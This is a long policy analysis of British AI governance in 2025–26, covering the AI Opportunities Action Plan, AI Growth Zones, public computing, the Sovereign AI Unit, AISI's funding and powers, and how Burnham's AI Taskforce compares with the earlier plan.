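- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
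- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

He wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to adopt these principles in a "Manchester Compact" when Britain holds its presidency in 2027. The leaders' summit is in November of that year, and Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. These will build on a first list of priorities that Narayan promised on the day of his October speech. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri had argued two weeks earlier that AISI could be an "honest broker"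 because neither AI superpower had created it.

British law does not yet require these standards. AISI can check a developer's models if the developer agrees, and on 30 November Burnham offered companies AISI's help with evaluation but did not require them to accept it. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will make organisations report serious attacks within 24 hours, but the government describes it as protecting essential services, data centres and IT providers. A developer that lost control of its own model in a test might therefore not have to tell anyone. The first guardrail, a reliable method of control, is even further from becoming law, because AISI's directors say nobody has shown that such a method exists.

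The domestic measures were more concrete, and most concerned cyber security. An attack in the last full week of November had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. Burnham told MPs that its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools, though the investigation was unfinished. He also said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

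He asked for an investigation into the cause, asked Romeo to review every department's defences, and asked the department to hold an expert-led review of the lessons for the rest of government. The Bill would set tougher rules for hospitals and water companies, and the government will amend it to promise another review, of whether those rules should also cover government services. A National Cyber Action Plan was due on 9 December.

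If AISI receives a good share of the Budget's £500 million, it could examine more models and hire more people, but the money would not give it access to a company that refused it.

### Will AISI get legal powers?

By early December the government had announced no bill to give AISI statutory powers. In October 2025 a member of the Lords asked whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions. Replying for the government in *AI Security Institute*, Lloyd (2025) stressed its commitment to scientific research. ControlAI, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, says the government promised to make AISI a statutory body in its response to the January 2025 AI plan. The group wants a regulator that would license frontier developers and enforce bans on dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself without permission.

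A law could protect AISI from ministers by giving it a board, a duty to publish its findings and a legal status that a Prime Minister could not end with an announcement. Separately, a law could give AISI power over companies by requiring them to submit models for testing. Protection from ministers would address the worry about AISI sharing an office with the Taskforce. It would also be easier to pass, since it would impose no requirements on AI companies.

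Power over companies is harder to design. Developers may share less with a body that can punish them than with one that can only advise, and AISI has learned a great deal from models that companies shared voluntarily. Most leading developers are American. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company that received a conflicting request from the White House might release its model in Britain later. Narayan made a related point in October, when he said that openly distributed models made it impossible for any country to be an "isolated island".

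Byrne's committee is now the most likely source of a detailed proposal. Its inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance has no fixed end date, and Byrne has said it will propose the new rules Britain needs.

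## What did the January 2025 AI Opportunities Action Plan promise, and what was delivered?

When Burnham took office, the main statement of British AI policy was still the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. Matt Clifford, the technology investor who chaired ARIA, wrote it for Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary. Kyle's department published it as an independent report, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), so its 50 recommendations are Clifford's advice. The government made its own promises in a response published the same day under the same main title, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Ministers later measured their progress against these promises, which are often more cautious than Clifford's advice.

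Clifford wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker". He thought investing too little was much riskier than investing too much. If AI progress slowed, Britain would still benefit from the computers and skills it had paid for, and if progress continued, it would have some say over a technology that other countries would otherwise control.

### The 50 recommendations

Thirty of the recommendations cover what Clifford called foundations: computing power, data, skilled people and regulation. Nineteen concern adoption, of which sixteen are mainly about how the government uses and buys AI and three are about private businesses. Only one recommendation deals with home-grown AI companies, though Clifford gave it its own section of the plan.

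The table lists the main targets, with Clifford's deadlines and the government's.

| Recommendation | Clifford's deadline | Government's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a long-term plan for AI computing | Six months | Spring 2025 |
| Expand public AI computing at least twentyfold | 2030 | The 2030–31 financial year |
| Create AI Growth Zones for data centres | At least one "quickly" | A process for choosing more by spring 2025 |
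| Choose at least five public datasets to open to AI developers | "Rapidly" | Further details by summer 2025 |
| Start a scholarship scheme with 100 students | Within five years | Autumn 2026 |
| Find "quick wins" for AI in public services | Three months | Summer 2025 |
| Create a unit to back British AI companies | None | Further details by spring 2025 |

Clifford's best-known target is a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers that researchers and small companies can use free of charge. He assumed that by 2030 a pound would buy eight times as much computing, which implies spending about two and a half times as much on chips.

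Clifford also assumed that AI's computing requirements would keep growing fourfold every year. That is about a thousandfold in five years, so British researchers could fall further behind the largest companies even if the government met its target. Clifford recognised part of the problem, writing that the country had to "run to stand still". He expected privately owned data centres to supply most of Britain's computing, with the public machines reserved for national priorities.

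### Scan, Pilot, Scale

Clifford found good uses of AI across the public sector, but thought most were small and isolated. He proposed spreading them through a method called "Scan, Pilot, Scale".

**Scan** means finding out which problems AI could help with. An AI lead for each of Starmer's five "missions", his main policy goals, would look for uses. A central team would follow new products, and officials would meet suppliers to learn what was coming and explain what they needed. Clifford hoped this would stop departments from buying AI without knowing what it could do, and suppliers from building products nobody in government wanted.

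**Pilot** means testing an idea quickly and publishing the results. Officials would use a common framework to decide whether to build a tool, buy one or hold a competition. They would have a team to build prototypes and a place to experiment with data, AI models and computing power. To attract specialists, Clifford recommended paying at least 75% of the private-sector rate for technical AI jobs. He wanted small sums to be easy to obtain, with more checks as spending grew, because a start-up can't afford months of paperwork for a short trial.

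**Scale** means spreading a successful pilot beyond the organisation that tried it. Clifford proposed a central service to do this, with senior support and its own money, so that each hospital or council would not have to find a budget and negotiate a contract alone. Common technology and reusable code would make tools easier to move between organisations. His example was the NHS's AI Diagnostic Fund, which had given £21 million to twelve imaging networks covering 66 hospital trusts.

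### DSIT's responsibility for the plan

Kyle set up an AI Opportunities Unit in DSIT to report to him on progress across government. The response also named lead departments and involved DSIT in nearly all the work. The education department would lead on lifelong skills, for example, and the business department would help push regulators to support innovation.

The response assigned all sixteen recommendations on how the government uses and buys AI to DSIT and its digital teams, and none to the departments for health, education or justice. He had written that the plan would need "a whole of government commitment", but the response made DSIT responsible for AI adoption in services it did not control.

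The promises were modest. The government agreed to the central scaling service, but said only that DSIT would "scope" it. For ten of the twelve recommendations under Scan, Pilot, Scale, it set a deadline for giving an update rather than completing the work.

Wiggin's *AI Opportunities Action Plan is published*, a law firm's summary, reported that the government accepted 47 of the plan's 50 recommendations in full and two in part. Those two concerned a copyright-cleared collection of British media for training AI and visas for graduates of leading foreign universities. The government was already consulting on the remaining recommendation, copyright reform. Six months later Feryal Clark, a DSIT minister, told Parliament that the government had accepted all 50, according to Parallel Parliament. As examples of progress, she cited two meetings of an AI Energy Council, an agreement with Anthropic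 and the opening of applications for Growth Zones.

### Early criticism

*The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan somewhat quiet on risks* (2025), by the software consultancy Scott Logic, praised some of the investments but criticised Clifford for leaving out most of the dangers. That criticism is a little unfair, because he recommended more money for AISI and new tools for checking whether AI systems work as intended. But he treated safety mainly as a way to encourage adoption, and said little about what the government should do if a public service's AI went wrong.

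The government's response went further than Clifford on this point. DSIT promised to consult on legislation covering the most powerful models. It also planned to make AISI a statutory body, but has not yet done so.

Other critics doubted that the public sector was ready. The Open Data Institute, which campaigns for better use of data, warned in *Can the AI Opportunities Action Plan deliver?* that popular chatbots often gave wrong answers about public services. It blamed this partly on the government for publishing data in formats that AI systems can't easily use. DSIT later responded directly with guidelines on the problem, though departments still have to follow them.

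In *The AI opportunity*, from the think tank Future Governance Forum, a contributor argued that some of Clifford's recommendations were too narrow because they started from AI and not from the wider needs of government. The contributor compared this to "overfitting" in machine learning, where a model fits its training data too closely to work well on anything new.

Two official reviews soon supported this concern. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, found that the government had no common approach to the few large suppliers that dominate technology markets, according to Quinn's *UK Government Must Rethink Tech Procurement, Says NAO*. In March 2025, the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* identified old computer systems and poor data as threats to adoption. Of the 72 highest-risk old systems the government had prioritised, 21 still had no money for repairs.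 A department that accepts every AI recommendation may still be unable to connect a new tool to records held on a 1990s system.

### Thirty-eight out of fifty

On 29 January 2026 the government published its one-year progress report, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). Kendall, by then Technology Secretary, wrote that the government had met 38 of the 50 actions, "three-quarters of the Plan". That figure counts the actions on which DSIT judged the government's commitments to have been met. This is an easier test than carrying out Clifford's recommendations, since some commitments were only to explore or scope an idea.

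The results described in the report were of very different kinds.

| Result | Examples from the first year |
|---|---|
| A document | UK Compute Roadmap; guidelines on government data; AI Commercial Strategy |
| A new unit or fund | Sovereign AI Unit; AI Growth Zone Delivery Unit; unit on AI and the future of work |
| A planned trial | AI tutoring in schools; AI help with planning decisions |
| Something people were using | Isambard-AI supercomputer; AI checks on chest X-rays; Minute in 22 councils; online AI courses |

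Documents and units don't improve a service until somebody puts them to use, and most of the new units had barely started work. Both can still be useful. The government had lacked a computing strategy, and a data guideline could help hundreds of officials.

The strongest result for the public was in the NHS, where AI helped with a third of chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. The government continued and expanded a good programme that began before the plan. It came from the AI Diagnostic Fund, which Clifford had held up as an example and which was already supporting tools in more than half of England's acute hospital trusts by January 2025.

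DSIT reported that more than a million AI courses had been delivered towards a goal of training 10 million workers by 2030. The number of workers trained may be lower because one person can take several courses. A short online course also may not change how anyone works.

techUK, the technology industry's trade association, strongly welcomed the update and saw the most progress in foundational areas. Feng Li, a professor at Bayes Business School, was much less impressed. Li, in *The AI Action Plan and Britain's Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth*, argued that the government's public dashboard measured money allocated, programmes launched and reports published, while the use of AI in the economy remained "shallow". He offered no figures for this, and one year is too short to expect a change in national growth. But his point about the dashboard is fair, as the table suggests.

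### AI Growth Zones

Clifford's fourth recommendation was to create AI Growth Zones, where data centres would get faster planning decisions and better access to electricity. He suggested former industrial towns and coastal Scotland, which already have energy supplies and need investment. The government chose Culham in Oxfordshire as the first zone, with plans for a 100-megawatt data centre that could grow to 500 megawatts.

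By January 2026 the government had designated five AI Growth Zones: Oxfordshire, the North East, North Wales, South Wales and Lanarkshire. Ministers announced the Lanarkshire zone to Parliament in the same statement as the 38-out-of-50 figure, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone and AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). DSIT credited the zones with £28.2 billion of investment and more than 15,000 jobs, and gave each £5 million to encourage local businesses to use AI.

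Designating a zone is quick, but building a data centre in it takes years. Shortly before the report, City AM's *'Ambition and delivery are not aligned'* found that only one of the four zones then announced had begun preparing the ground, so most of the £28.2 billion was money that companies had said they would spend but had not yet spent.

Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* cites figures from the property data firm Search Acumen for South Oxfordshire, the district that includes Culham, the first zone. The district had one relevant planning permission in 2025, down from five in 2024. This is weak evidence alone, because a single permission can cover a very large site and developers need time to prepare applications, but it gives no sign that the zone sped anything up in its first year.

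Electricity was the main obstacle. City AM reported that developers often faced waits of eight to ten years for a grid connection, especially around London and the South East. In November 2025 the government set out plans to remove speculative projects from the queue, reserve capacity for AI Growth Zones and let developers build some high-voltage connections themselves. These measures address the right problem, but they came ten months after the government announced the first zone.

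When ministers announced the North East zone in September 2025, they said it could attract up to £20 billion. The figure was DSIT's estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, and nobody had committed the money. EuropeanPowell (2026), in *Zoned by the Applicants*, explains that the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption established this through a freedom of information request. EuropeanPowell, a blogger who advised on the group's report, adds that ten large data centres in the region already had planning permission six months before the zone existed. The group also found that businesses made up 79% of the organisations at ministers' meetings on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026.

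The job estimates had a similar weakness. In reply to another information request, DSIT (2025) explained how it had reached the figure of "more than 5,000 jobs" for South Wales. It started with a data centre at Cambois in Northumberland, which it expected to create 1,200 construction jobs and 400 permanent ones. It scaled these numbers up for the larger capacity planned in South Wales, then multiplied the result by about 1.5 to 1.6, a common way of allowing for work at suppliers and local businesses. However, three-quarters of the direct jobs at Cambois would end when construction finished, and a data centre with three times the power does not necessarily need three times the staff.

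Foxglove (2026), a group that campaigns on technology and the law, challenged a separate claim of 4,000 jobs for the North East zone. Ministers had told Dame Chi Onwurah that this figure came from Northumberland County Council.

Two Guardian investigations raised further doubts in 2026. The first, in March, described the data centre industry as full of "phantom investments", according to Capacity's *UK AI data centre investments* (2026). The second, in July, reported that the developers of the £8.2 billion Lanarkshire project had misrepresented their plans to bring a nuclear reactor's worth of power to a rural site, as summarised in Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026).

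The Lanarkshire zone attracted a £300 million investment in August, when the computer company Dell set up a Scottish base. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment* (2026), shows that Burnham's government had kept the programme. Power supply remained a problem. In September, Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reported that a large private project might not get enough electricity this decade. John Healey, the Chancellor, promised faster grid connections in the autumn Budget, but Koopman (2026), in *Healey's grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls*, found that projects were also getting stuck in the planning system.

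### Public computing and data

The government published its computing strategy, the UK Compute Roadmap, in July 2025, roughly within Clifford's six months but after the spring deadline ministers had set themselves. Computer Weekly reported that the roadmap put the twentyfold target at 420 exaflops by 2030. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second.

DSIT's anniversary infographic showed computing capacity growing tenfold in a year, from 2 exaflops in 2024 to 21 in 2025 (DSIT counts the twentyfold expansion from the 2025 figure). Most of the increase came from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. It was already under construction when Labour took office in July 2024, so it did not result from the plan, although the government did finish it and open it to researchers.

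Progress then paused. In April 2026 Narayan told MPs, in an answer published by Parallel Parliament, that Isambard-AI had about 5,448 AI chips and Dawn, a smaller machine in Cambridge, had about 1,024, the same numbers as in July 2025. In January 2026 the government had promised to make the Cambridge site six times more powerful by spring, for £36 million.

The new Cambridge supercomputer, Zenith, opened in June, according to the University of Cambridge's *DSIT Minister attends launch of Cambridge Zenith AI supercomputer*. It was only slightly late and adds real capacity. But Dawn was the smaller of the two sites, so multiplying its power by six raises the total by much less than six times. To reach 420 exaflops, the government will have to build most of the capacity in the second half of the decade.

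The government has set aside up to £2 billion until 2030, including £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. Clifford had asked for a ten-year investment commitment. The government promised a ten-year roadmap, but the funding covers about half that time.

The Edinburgh machine also shows the harm that slow decisions can do. The National Audit Office's *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026) found that DSIT and UKRI had waited too long to replace ARCHER2, the current national supercomputer for general science. The NAO expected ARCHER2 to close 13 months before its successor could start, although UKRI thought it could limit the harm to researchers. Most of this delay predates Clifford, who left general scientific computing out of his review but urged the government to settle the question quickly. The NAO also noted that DSIT had no overall computing strategy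 "until recently", which is a good reason to have the Roadmap, even though it is only a document.

By November the business department had published a first evaluation of the AI Research Resource by the consultants London Economics. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, describes it as a study of how the machines were set up and first used, so the evaluation came too early to show what research they have made possible.

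The National Data Library, a programme for making public data easier for researchers and companies to use safely, was meant to address the shortage of good data. The government had promised it before Clifford reported. He made seven recommendations about data, and the first was to choose at least five valuable public datasets.

The library received more than £100 million in the 2025 Spending Review. By January 2026 it had published its guidelines and asked researchers and companies which data they wanted, but DSIT said it had only "begun" to open up the datasets. DSIT's main examples were a health data service, for which the government and the research charity Wellcome had committed up to £600 million, and a collection of school materials for AI tools. The health data service had just appointed its chief executive, and researchers could not yet use it.

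### Spreading AI tools in public services

Clifford's recommendation 39, a central scaling service, was the most important for public services because it addressed the stage where he thought most pilots failed. The one-year report describes several tools that were spreading, but no single service with its own budget for spreading them.

Different parts of government took charge of different tools. The housing department was preparing a version of Minute, i.AI's note-taker for meetings, for every council. Minute had reached 1,000 officials in 22 councils, but England alone has more than 300 councils, so this use was still a large pilot. DSIT expected to offer Extract, which reads old planning documents, to all councils by spring 2026.

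The government was also paying for a tool to help planners decide simple applications, and aimed for regional trials by May 2026 and a national launch in 2027. It planned school trials of AI tutors, which might eventually help 450,000 disadvantaged pupils. In January 2025 ministers had chosen Caddy, an i.AI assistant for people who give advice to the public, as one of the first pilots to expand, but it does not appear in the progress report.

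This approach has some advantages, because the housing department knows councils better than DSIT did and a tool for planners needs different support from one for teachers. But each tool then depends on one department's budget and interest, which is the fragmentation Clifford wanted to avoid.

Progress on buying AI was mixed. DSIT created faster tenders that aim to get a regional product built within six months, and i.AI became a single point of contact for suppliers. However, DSIT and the Cabinet Office moved the deadline for an AI procurement framework, which the Public Accounts Committee had requested, from January to September 2026, according to Beyond the Vote (2026). They also postponed a system for tracking spending on repairs to old computers from January to the autumn. Both projects would make AI easier to introduce, but they were still unfinished when DSIT closed in July.

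### The Sovereign AI Unit

The plan's final recommendation was a unit to give Britain a stake in the most advanced AI. Clifford did not expect the market alone to produce a rival to the leading developers. He wanted the government to invest in promising companies and help create new ones, as Japan and Singapore had done to build up industries in the 1960s. The government could also offer these companies things private investors don't have, such as public data, supercomputer time and contacts in national security.

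The government set up the Sovereign AI Unit in 2025. In its first year it gave researchers and start-ups time on public supercomputers and spent £8 million on OpenBind, a project to create data for drug discovery. It also expanded a fellowship programme for AI researchers.

DSIT planned to launch the investment fund in April 2026 with up to £500 million and James Wise, a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton Capital, as chair. By June the fund had made its first investment, in the AI infrastructure company Callosum, according to the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan*. techUK later reported that the fund had stakes in three companies and agreements to give computing time to six more.

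That is a reasonable start for a fund open for only a few months. DSIT carried out this recommendation more fully than the one on scaling because it could create a fund itself, without needing hospitals or councils to change anything.

The fund may be too small for what Clifford wanted. British AI companies raised £6 billion from investors in 2025, twelve times the fund's maximum size. The unit can help a young company grow and perhaps stay in Britain, but it can't pay for a competitor to the largest American developers. Its supercomputer time may be more valuable to start-ups than its money, since they can also raise money from private investors, few of whom own a supercomputer.

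## How do the Taskforce's goals compare with the 2025 plan?

In January 2025 Starmer's government gave dates for almost all of Matt Clifford's 50 recommendations. When Burnham's government launched the AI Taskforce eighteen months later, it described what it hoped AI would do for the country but gave no dates, sums or targets. Since then ministers have funded the continuation of several of the old plan's programmes and added substantial funding for security. In public services, the Taskforce so far looks more like a new way of carrying out the 2025 plan than a replacement for it.

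### Aims without targets

Burnham, Narayan and Vallance set out their hopes in *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Burnham wanted AI to drive "good growth in every postcode". Narayan wanted to "reindustrialise with AI, secure our country, and support our public services". Vallance called the potential to transform public services and drive growth "immense", and said he intended "to make sure we deliver on it".

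These are aims rather than commitments, because nobody could later show that the government had missed them. "Good growth in every postcode" is also Burnham's slogan for his economic policy as a whole. The Cabinet Office used it in July to describe the work of No.10 North, and it is the title of a chapter in HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026). If a struggling town grows faster in 2028, ministers could credit AI, devolution or cheaper energy, and it would be very hard to tell which had caused it.

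Reindustrialisation is mostly the job of the business department (DBIST). The Cabinet Office gave DBIST the "reindustrialisation agenda" in its July fact sheet. Narayan can pursue it as a DBIST minister, but the Taskforce would be helping with a policy that Jonathan Reynolds runs.

The aim for public services fits the Taskforce's remit best, but it is vague. Transforming a service could mean shorter waits, fewer staff, better decisions or just new software. DSIT set a more specific goal in January 2026, when it wanted an AI tool for planning officers to halve the time taken by the most straightforward applications. A council can check this by timing those applications before and after it starts using the tool.

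### The autumn Budget

The new government's first large sums for AI came in the Budget of 28 October. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put the total for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700 million. John Healey, the Chancellor, had announced much of it four days earlier. The main items in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) include:

- £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats
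- £130 million for two cyber defence programmes
- £120 million more for the AI Security Institute (AISI)
- £60 million more for the Sovereign AI Fund
- £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and industries

The items for biosecurity, cyber defence and AISI come to £415 million, more than half of the total. In this part of the package, public services are mainly something to protect. The Treasury argues that better protection "will help drive adoption across businesses and public services". This is plausible, since a hospital has good reason not to install a new AI tool that it fears could let attackers in. But even with better security, the hospital would still have to pay for the tool, train its staff and sort out its old records.

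The package also strongly emphasises national independence. Narayan said in the announcement that Britain could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas", and the Treasury promised new work on AI chip design in Edinburgh. Yet the biosecurity laboratory will receive up to £200 million in credits to use models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies. This is probably a sensible deal for the laboratory, but it shows how far Britain is from independence.

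The research on jobs follows work that DSIT had already begun. In January it announced a Future of Work Unit to study AI's effect on employment and advise on new policies. Healey promised an approach that "doesn't leave workers behind". Kendall had made a similar point in a June speech on AI adoption, saying that workers often know best where innovation is needed.

Larger decisions about public services will probably come in 2027. The Treasury wrote in the Budget that Burnham and Healey would set out their vision in a 10 Year Plan and the next spending review, due in 2027. Spending reviews set the budgets of the departments responsible for hospitals, schools and councils. The Taskforce can help those departments use money they already have, but an expensive national programme would normally need to be funded through the review. This timing partly explains the Taskforce's vagueness in its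 first few months.

Narayan has also started to back particular products. On 2 December he named two British AI companies as the first winners of a government support scheme, a more concrete result than the launch had produced. But choosing two suppliers still falls far short of getting AI into most public services.

### The two programmes compared

The table compares Clifford's plan, including what Starmer's ministers did to carry it out, with the Taskforce and the related work of Burnham's government.

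| | 2025 plan | Taskforce and Burnham's government |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Growth, better services and a British stake in advanced AI | The same, with more about security and industry |
| Scope | 50 recommendations, from supercomputers to skills | AI strategy and public-sector adoption, with much of the rest in DBIST |
| Owner | DSIT, with help from other departments | Cabinet Office, DBIST and DDCMS |
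| Method for public services | Scan, Pilot, Scale | Leadership from the centre; no method set out at the launch |
| Adoption by business | Industry champions, advice and grants | DBIST, with Narayan as minister |
| Regional aims | AI Growth Zones and local growth plans | The same zones, No.10 North and a new centre in Manchester |
| Money | Up to £2 billion for computing, up to £500 million for British AI companies, more than £200 million for adoption | More than £700 million in the 2026 Budget, over half of it for security |
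| Deadlines | For almost every recommendation | None at the launch, but several inherited from 2025 |
| Measures of success | A dashboard of completed actions | None at the launch |
| Treatment of risk | Money for AISI and a promised consultation on legislation | More money for AISI and defence, and four principles for an international agreement |

**Public services.** Clifford's 2025 plan set out a detailed method, "Scan, Pilot, Scale", but relied on a department with little influence over the others. The Taskforce has better access to the Prime Minister, but at its launch the government did not explain how it would choose tools, test them or extend their use. The Taskforce could use Clifford's method, which is sensible and already familiar to officials.

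The Taskforce has also joined work that was already under way. In January 2026 the Government Digital Service (GDS) launched a unit called CustomerFirst to redesign important government services, starting with a project at the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency, according to the UK government's *Roadmap quarterly report*. A licensing service is an obvious place to use AI, and if the Taskforce takes an interest in it, the agency will get advice on the same service from teams in two departments.

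**Business adoption.** This part of the old programme was growing when Burnham took over. In June Kendall announced what she called an initial adoption package, worth more than £200 million. It expanded BridgeAI, which matches British companies with British AI suppliers and gives them practical help, to £100 million. DSIT had said in January that the scheme would support "thousands of businesses" before the end of this Parliament. That could help those firms, but Britain has more than five million businesses, so most will have to adopt AI without it.

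Starmer's ministers had a bolder ambition for the whole economy. According to the UK government, Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, wanted Britain to achieve the fastest AI adoption in the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. Kendall stated the same aim in the January report. This ambition is easier to test than "good growth in every postcode", because surveys can compare countries, but the result depends on what "fastest" means. A country where few firms use AI can have the fastest growth in adoption and still be well behind. The government did not repeat the ambition in the Taskforce's launch announcement, which emphasised spreading the benefits within Britain.

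**Regions.** Burnham talks about regions more than Starmer did, but the 2025 plan covered them too. Under recommendation 49, DSIT was to work with devolved and local government to find opportunities for AI and, within twelve months, include them in Local Growth Plans, which set out how areas hope to develop their economies. DSIT also promised to consider regional growth when it chose the AI Growth Zones.

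The reorganisation could make this work easier. In July the Cabinet Office took over local growth policy from the Treasury and the housing department and gave it to No.10 North, which is in the OPMC with the Taskforce. Taskforce staff who want councils to use AI now have colleagues who deal with those councils about growth every week. DSIT had to go through other departments to reach councils.

The first regional investments are in only two cities. The Treasury's new AI Centre of Excellence will be in Manchester, and the chip design work will be in Edinburgh, already a centre for computing. Both are good choices if the aim is to build on existing strengths. People in smaller towns are more likely to notice AI through their council, school or GP, so the promise to "every postcode" depends heavily on the public-services work.

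The Taskforce had no deadlines at its launch, but Burnham's government has inherited many. DSIT wanted to introduce the planning tool nationally in 2027, and to train 10 million workers in AI skills and complete the twentyfold expansion of public computing by 2030. Four of the recommendations on skills fell due in autumn 2026, just after DSIT closed. DSIT had already launched one of them, a scholarship scheme named after the computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones. The others were to expand AI fellowships, create new education routes into AI and make the AI workforce more diverse.

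Success in public services will be harder to judge because the government did not know how much AI it was already using. In February 2026 an MP asked how many AI tools central government used. Ian Murray, then a DSIT minister, replied that there was "no single mandated reporting mechanism" that counted them all, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). He added that work under the 2025 plan was making reporting more consistent.

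A simple count of tools would be a poor target, because a tool that three people have tried counts as much as one that 3,000 people use every day. But without a record of how departments were using AI in July 2026, the Taskforce will struggle to show what it has changed, since departments were already adopting AI before it existed and would have continued without it. It would be fairly easy to ask every department now which tools it uses, how many staff use them and what for, and to repeat the survey each year.

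The tone has changed most on risk. Clifford presented safety largely as a way to give people enough confidence to use AI. On 30 November Burnham told MPs that AI "needs to be preserved as a force for good", according to the transcript Byrne published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). He still expected "huge societal gains" within a decade, especially in health research and productivity, but he spent most of the exchange on cyber attacks and loss of control. The four principles he proposed resemble recommendations Byrne's committee had published about two weeks earlier. Burnham also suggested that independent experts could work inside AI companies to check how they manage risk.

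However, the 2025 response was more specific about legislation, promising a consultation and a statutory AISI. Burnham's government has spent more on security and spoken more urgently about the dangers, but it has not committed to a bill.

### Does the 2025 plan still stand?

The 2025 plan has no legal force, so a new Prime Minister can let it lapse without announcing it. The main evidence of its status is therefore what ministers do.

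The government has kept several of the 2025 plan's largest programmes. The Budget added money to the Sovereign AI Fund, which came from Clifford's final recommendation, and to AISI, which he had wanted the government to expand. In August, ministers also celebrated Dell's investment in the Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, still described DSIT's plan as Britain's "central AI strategy document" in a 30 July entry in its database of AI policies. That is weaker evidence, because an OECD analyst, not the government, wrote the entry, and did so little more than a week after Burnham announced the end of DSIT.

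It is less clear who keeps track of the 50 recommendations. DSIT's AI Opportunities Unit used to do it, and reported to the Technology Secretary, a post that no longer exists. The public could follow progress on a DSIT dashboard, published in January 2026. No.10's data science team had built it, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*

The Taskforce is the most likely body to take over tracking the plan from DSIT, because it is responsible for AI strategy and No.10 is part of the same office. The job also takes more work now. DSIT could check on most of the recommendations by asking its own staff, but its successor needs answers from at least three departments, each of which may prefer to report on its own priorities.

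Some of the recommendations no longer fit as written. Clifford wanted each of Starmer's five missions to have an AI lead, and the boards in charge of those missions to run national tenders. The Cabinet Office did not mention the missions in its July fact sheet or in the Taskforce's launch announcement. The recommendations could still be used under different labels, since a health department needs someone to look for uses of AI whatever the Prime Minister calls his goals.

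The 2025 plan's recommendation on copyright came closest to being abandoned. Clifford wanted the UK's rules on text and data mining, in which developers analyse large collections of works, to be at least as competitive as the European Union's. Starmer's ministers stopped favouring an opt-out for copyright owners in March 2026, four months before Burnham took office, so the change of government did not cause the shift.

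The best-known programme Burnham ended, the digital identity scheme, was not among the 50 recommendations. The Cabinet Office was consulting the public on it in early 2026 and has since passed digital identity policy to DDCMS. The cancellation could still affect AI in public services, because an assistant handling a benefit claim has to confirm the claimant's identity. GDS's One Login can do part of that job, so the loss is probably only a minor problem.

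### Following one recommendation

Recommendation 39 is a good test of what the reorganisation changed. In it, Clifford proposed a central service, with senior support and its own funding, to scale up successful pilots.

In January 2025 DSIT was responsible for the recommendation, and it agreed only to "scope" a service that "takes successful pilots and drives wide implementation". A year later several tools were spreading, but different departments were running them separately.

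The Taskforce now leads on public-sector adoption, so it is the natural body to handle recommendation 39 in 2026. Its remit is also close to what DSIT had agreed to scope, since both involve getting the public sector to use AI more widely.

Narayan and Vallance can provide the senior support Clifford wanted, but the Taskforce has no published budget. If it wanted police forces to use Minute, the note-taking tool, Vallance could persuade Burnham that it was a good idea, and ministers could encourage chief constables. But each force would still have to find the money, a problem Clifford's proposal was meant to avoid.

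Recommendation 41 of the plan was for shared technology that could run AI services with "tens or hundreds of millions of citizen interactions". DSIT planned to learn from Singapore's government technology agency and build on what GDS and the Incubator for AI (i.AI) already had. Both teams are now in DDCMS, so the shared technology probably belongs there too.

A tool for millions of people needs a team that persuades organisations to use it and technology that can cope with the demand. DSIT was responsible for both in 2025, although it made slow progress. In 2026 the Taskforce is responsible for persuading organisations and GDS for the technology, so the Taskforce could persuade a hundred councils to adopt a tool before GDS is ready to run it for them.

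### A delivery arm or a new policy?

*Patrick Vallance returns as AI taskforce chair* (Saran, 2026) presents Vallance's return as a rethink on AI that borrowed from Britain's Covid taskforce. This interpretation has some merit. Burnham put AI next to his own office and gave it a chair who reports directly to him. He has connected it to devolution, and his ministers have spent far more of their new money on security than on adoption. The Taskforce's purpose includes the "direction" of the AI strategy as well as its implementation, so it can write a new one.

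For public services, though, most of the evidence points to continuity with the 2025 plan. In his foreword to the 2025 response, Starmer wrote that AI could boost growth, raise living standards and transform public services. Burnham's ministers want the same things. They inherited tools from GDS, i.AI and the old plan's programmes, and the Taskforce is meant to solve the problem Clifford described, that good pilots do not spread. A better-connected team may solve it where DSIT could not, but that would be better delivery of the same policy.

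The case for calling the policy new is much stronger on risk. The biosecurity laboratory, the extra money for cyber defence and the proposed international agreement go well beyond what Clifford recommended. But these measures came from the Treasury, AISI and Burnham, and depend little on the Taskforce's work on public-sector adoption.

The 10 Year Plan and the 2027 spending review could change this assessment. If they gave the Taskforce money to spread proven tools and a target, such as the share of hospitals using one by a certain date, it would have a programme of its own. Until then, the 2025 plan, which Clifford wrote for a department that no longer exists, is still the most useful guide to what the Taskforce should do in public services.

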